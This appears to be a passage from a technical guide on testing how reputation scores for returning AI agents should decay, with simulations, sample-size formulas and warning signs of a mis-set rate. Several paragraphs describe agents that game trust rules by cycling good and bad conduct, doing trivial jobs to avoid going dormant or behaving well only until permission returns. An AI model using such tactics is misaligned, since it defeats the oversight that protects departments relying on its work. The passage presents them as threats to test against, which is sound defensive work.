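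Morris and colleagues recommend starting small and including methods with known properties to reveal coding errors. The case below is simple enough to solve exactly. Every agent has the same record as the invoice agent, 18 accepted jobs and 2 rejected, and returns after 60 days. Healthy agents get 90% of jobs right, and altered ones get 50%. A reviewer judges every job, and an agent needs a score of 0.80 to post without approval.

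One rule has no decay. The other reduces the weight of old outcomes by 5% a day, so agents return with a score of 0.63 and work under supervision until they reach 0.80. Decay stops when they return.

| Result | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who rejects 5% of good jobs and misses 30% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| No decay: bad entries per altered agent before it loses permission | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| No decay: healthy agents that ever lose permission | 7% | 11% |
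| Fading: altered agents that ever regain permission | 14% | 31% |
| Fading: average supervised jobs before a healthy agent regains permission | 6 | 7 |

If a perfect reviewer checked only one entry in five, each altered agent would post about 15 bad entries under the rule without decay.

Fading prevents most of this harm, but every healthy agent has to work under supervision first. Whether this is worth it depends on how many agents have changed. If healthy agents succeed 90% of the time and changed agents 50%, the average success rate on a returning agent's first job stays above 80% until a quarter of the agents have changed. Below that share, supervising all of them costs more than it saves at the department's prices.

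### Step 5: Change the assumptions

The department should test combinations of decay rate, share of altered agents and reviewer error rates. Changing one at a time can miss combinations that cause trouble, such as a slow decay rate with a careless reviewer. Four decay rates, three shares of altered agents and two reviewers with different error rates give 24 combinations.

Each combination needs many runs, and the results should include a margin of error for chance variation. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical statistics articles with simulations and found that 93 didn't mention one. With 1,000 simulated healthy agents, a lockout rate of 7% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

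Some of the alterations should be small. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulates participants that turn malicious after building a reputation. Honest participants had a defect rate of 0.1% and malicious ones 0.15% or 0.2%, a difference much harder to spot than a fall from 90% to 50%. Reviewers may also make more mistakes on borderline work. When Chard and colleagues had a second language model re-rate 3,306 comments, it agreed closely with the first on very good and very bad comments but much less on those in the middle.

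The simulation should also include agents that know the rule and adapt to it. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent can exploit FIRE and three other trust models indefinitely with a well-chosen cycle of good and bad conduct. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) adapts five weaknesses from Kerr and Cohen's work to markets of language-model agents. They include delays before bad ratings become visible and cheating just before leaving the market. To test a decay rule, the department could add agents that do trivial jobs to avoid going dormant, wait for their failures to fade, or behave well only until they regain permission.

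A designer may not think of every way to game a rule. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes searching for such strategies with a genetic algorithm, which would evolve a population of 200 over 100 generations against each rule. The simulation hasn't been run yet, but its designers fixed the protocol in advance so that the results could count against their design. Before running its own test, the department should likewise write down which results would make it reject its decay rule.

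### How many returns are enough

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of cases needed to distinguish two rates:

*N* = ((1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁))²

Here *p*₀ is the success rate the test is meant to rule out, and *p*₁ is the rate under the competing rule. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The value of *z* is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and 1.28 for a 90% chance.

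| Rates to distinguish after 60 days | Returns for an 80% chance | Returns for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (static) and 0.70 (pull to neutral) | 45 | 63 |
| 0.86 (static) and 0.84 (outcome fading) | 2,444 | 3,306 |
| 0.70 (pull to neutral) and 0.47 (pull to zero) | 33 | 45 |

NIST also gives a small correction, which raises the numbers for distinguishing 0.86 from 0.70 to 51 and 69, so a department needs about 50 to 70 returns after similar silences. It will probably never collect the thousands it would need to distinguish 0.86 from 0.84, but such a small difference would rarely change a decision.

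Showing that the success rate falls as silences get longer takes more data, because the rate after short silences is also uncertain. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.86 and 0.70 requires about 105 returns in each group.

Reviewer errors further increase the number of returns needed. The careless reviewer in the simulation would record a rate of 0.70 as about 0.755, but would leave a rate of 0.86 about the same. This smaller gap raises the number of returns needed from the 45 in the table to about 101. Rechecking a sample of jobs can correct the recorded rate, but it adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to widen the range around the corrected rate to allow for this. In one of its examples, getting the width of that range below 0.1 takes about 200 rechecked answers. The department should recheck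 returning and busy agents separately, since a reviewer may make different mistakes on each group.

Checking a whole decay curve needs more data than rejecting a single score. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend validating a medical model on at least 100 cases of the event it predicts, and ideally 200 or more. If the event is a failed job and 30% of returning agents fail, it would take about 333 returns to observe 100 failures.

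Many departments will have far fewer returning agents. If 19 out of 25 succeed, the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.57 to 0.89, which includes both 0.70 and 0.86. The best remedy is for the department to wake idle agents and give them test tasks, so that it can collect returns after whatever lengths of silence it needs. The department can also pool similar agents and fit one decay rate to all silences instead of testing each length separately.

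Giving the same agents more jobs helps less than testing more agents, because an agent that has changed will tend to fail repeatedly. If the correlation between results from the same agent is 0.5, ten jobs from each of ten agents give only about as much information as 18 independent jobs.

Repeating an ordinary test every month and stopping as soon as one rule looks better produces too many false alarms. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides a range for the average difference between two forecasters' Brier scores that stays valid however often someone checks it. When the method was applied to two sources of baseball forecasts over 25,165 games, a clear difference emerged only after about 10,000 games.

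Until enough idle agents have returned to test the decay rule, the department is better off setting a fixed limit on unused access and supervising the return of every long-idle agent, whatever its score.

### Signs that a rate is wrong

A decay rate can pass these tests and become wrong later. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes the same problem in medicine, where the EuroSCORE risk model quickly became outdated because patients' outcomes improved. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system for COVID-19 patients that checked its calibration on a moving window of 2,000 patients and updated its model when the error exceeded a threshold.

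With fewer cases, the department can count failures. Among 30 returning agents with scores of about 0.70, it should expect 9 to fail. If the scores are right, there is only about a 3% chance of fewer than 4 or more than 14 failures.

Other signs can appear sooner:

| What the department notices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Almost every returning agent passes re-verification at the first attempt | Decay is too fast |
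| Owners schedule trivial jobs or register new names to avoid a falling score | Decay is too fast, or a new name starts too high |
| Failures cluster in the first few jobs after a silence | Decay is too slow |
| Agents idle for months still have top-tier permissions | Decay is too slow, the floor is too high, or the clock runs only on completed jobs |
| Scores are right on average but too high for agents that read outside documents | Different groups need different rates |
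| Busy agents' success rates fall as much as those of returning agents | Something other than silence has changed |

Failures usually show when a decay rate is too slow, but the department may miss the evidence that a rate is too fast unless it keeps giving trial jobs to agents with low scores.
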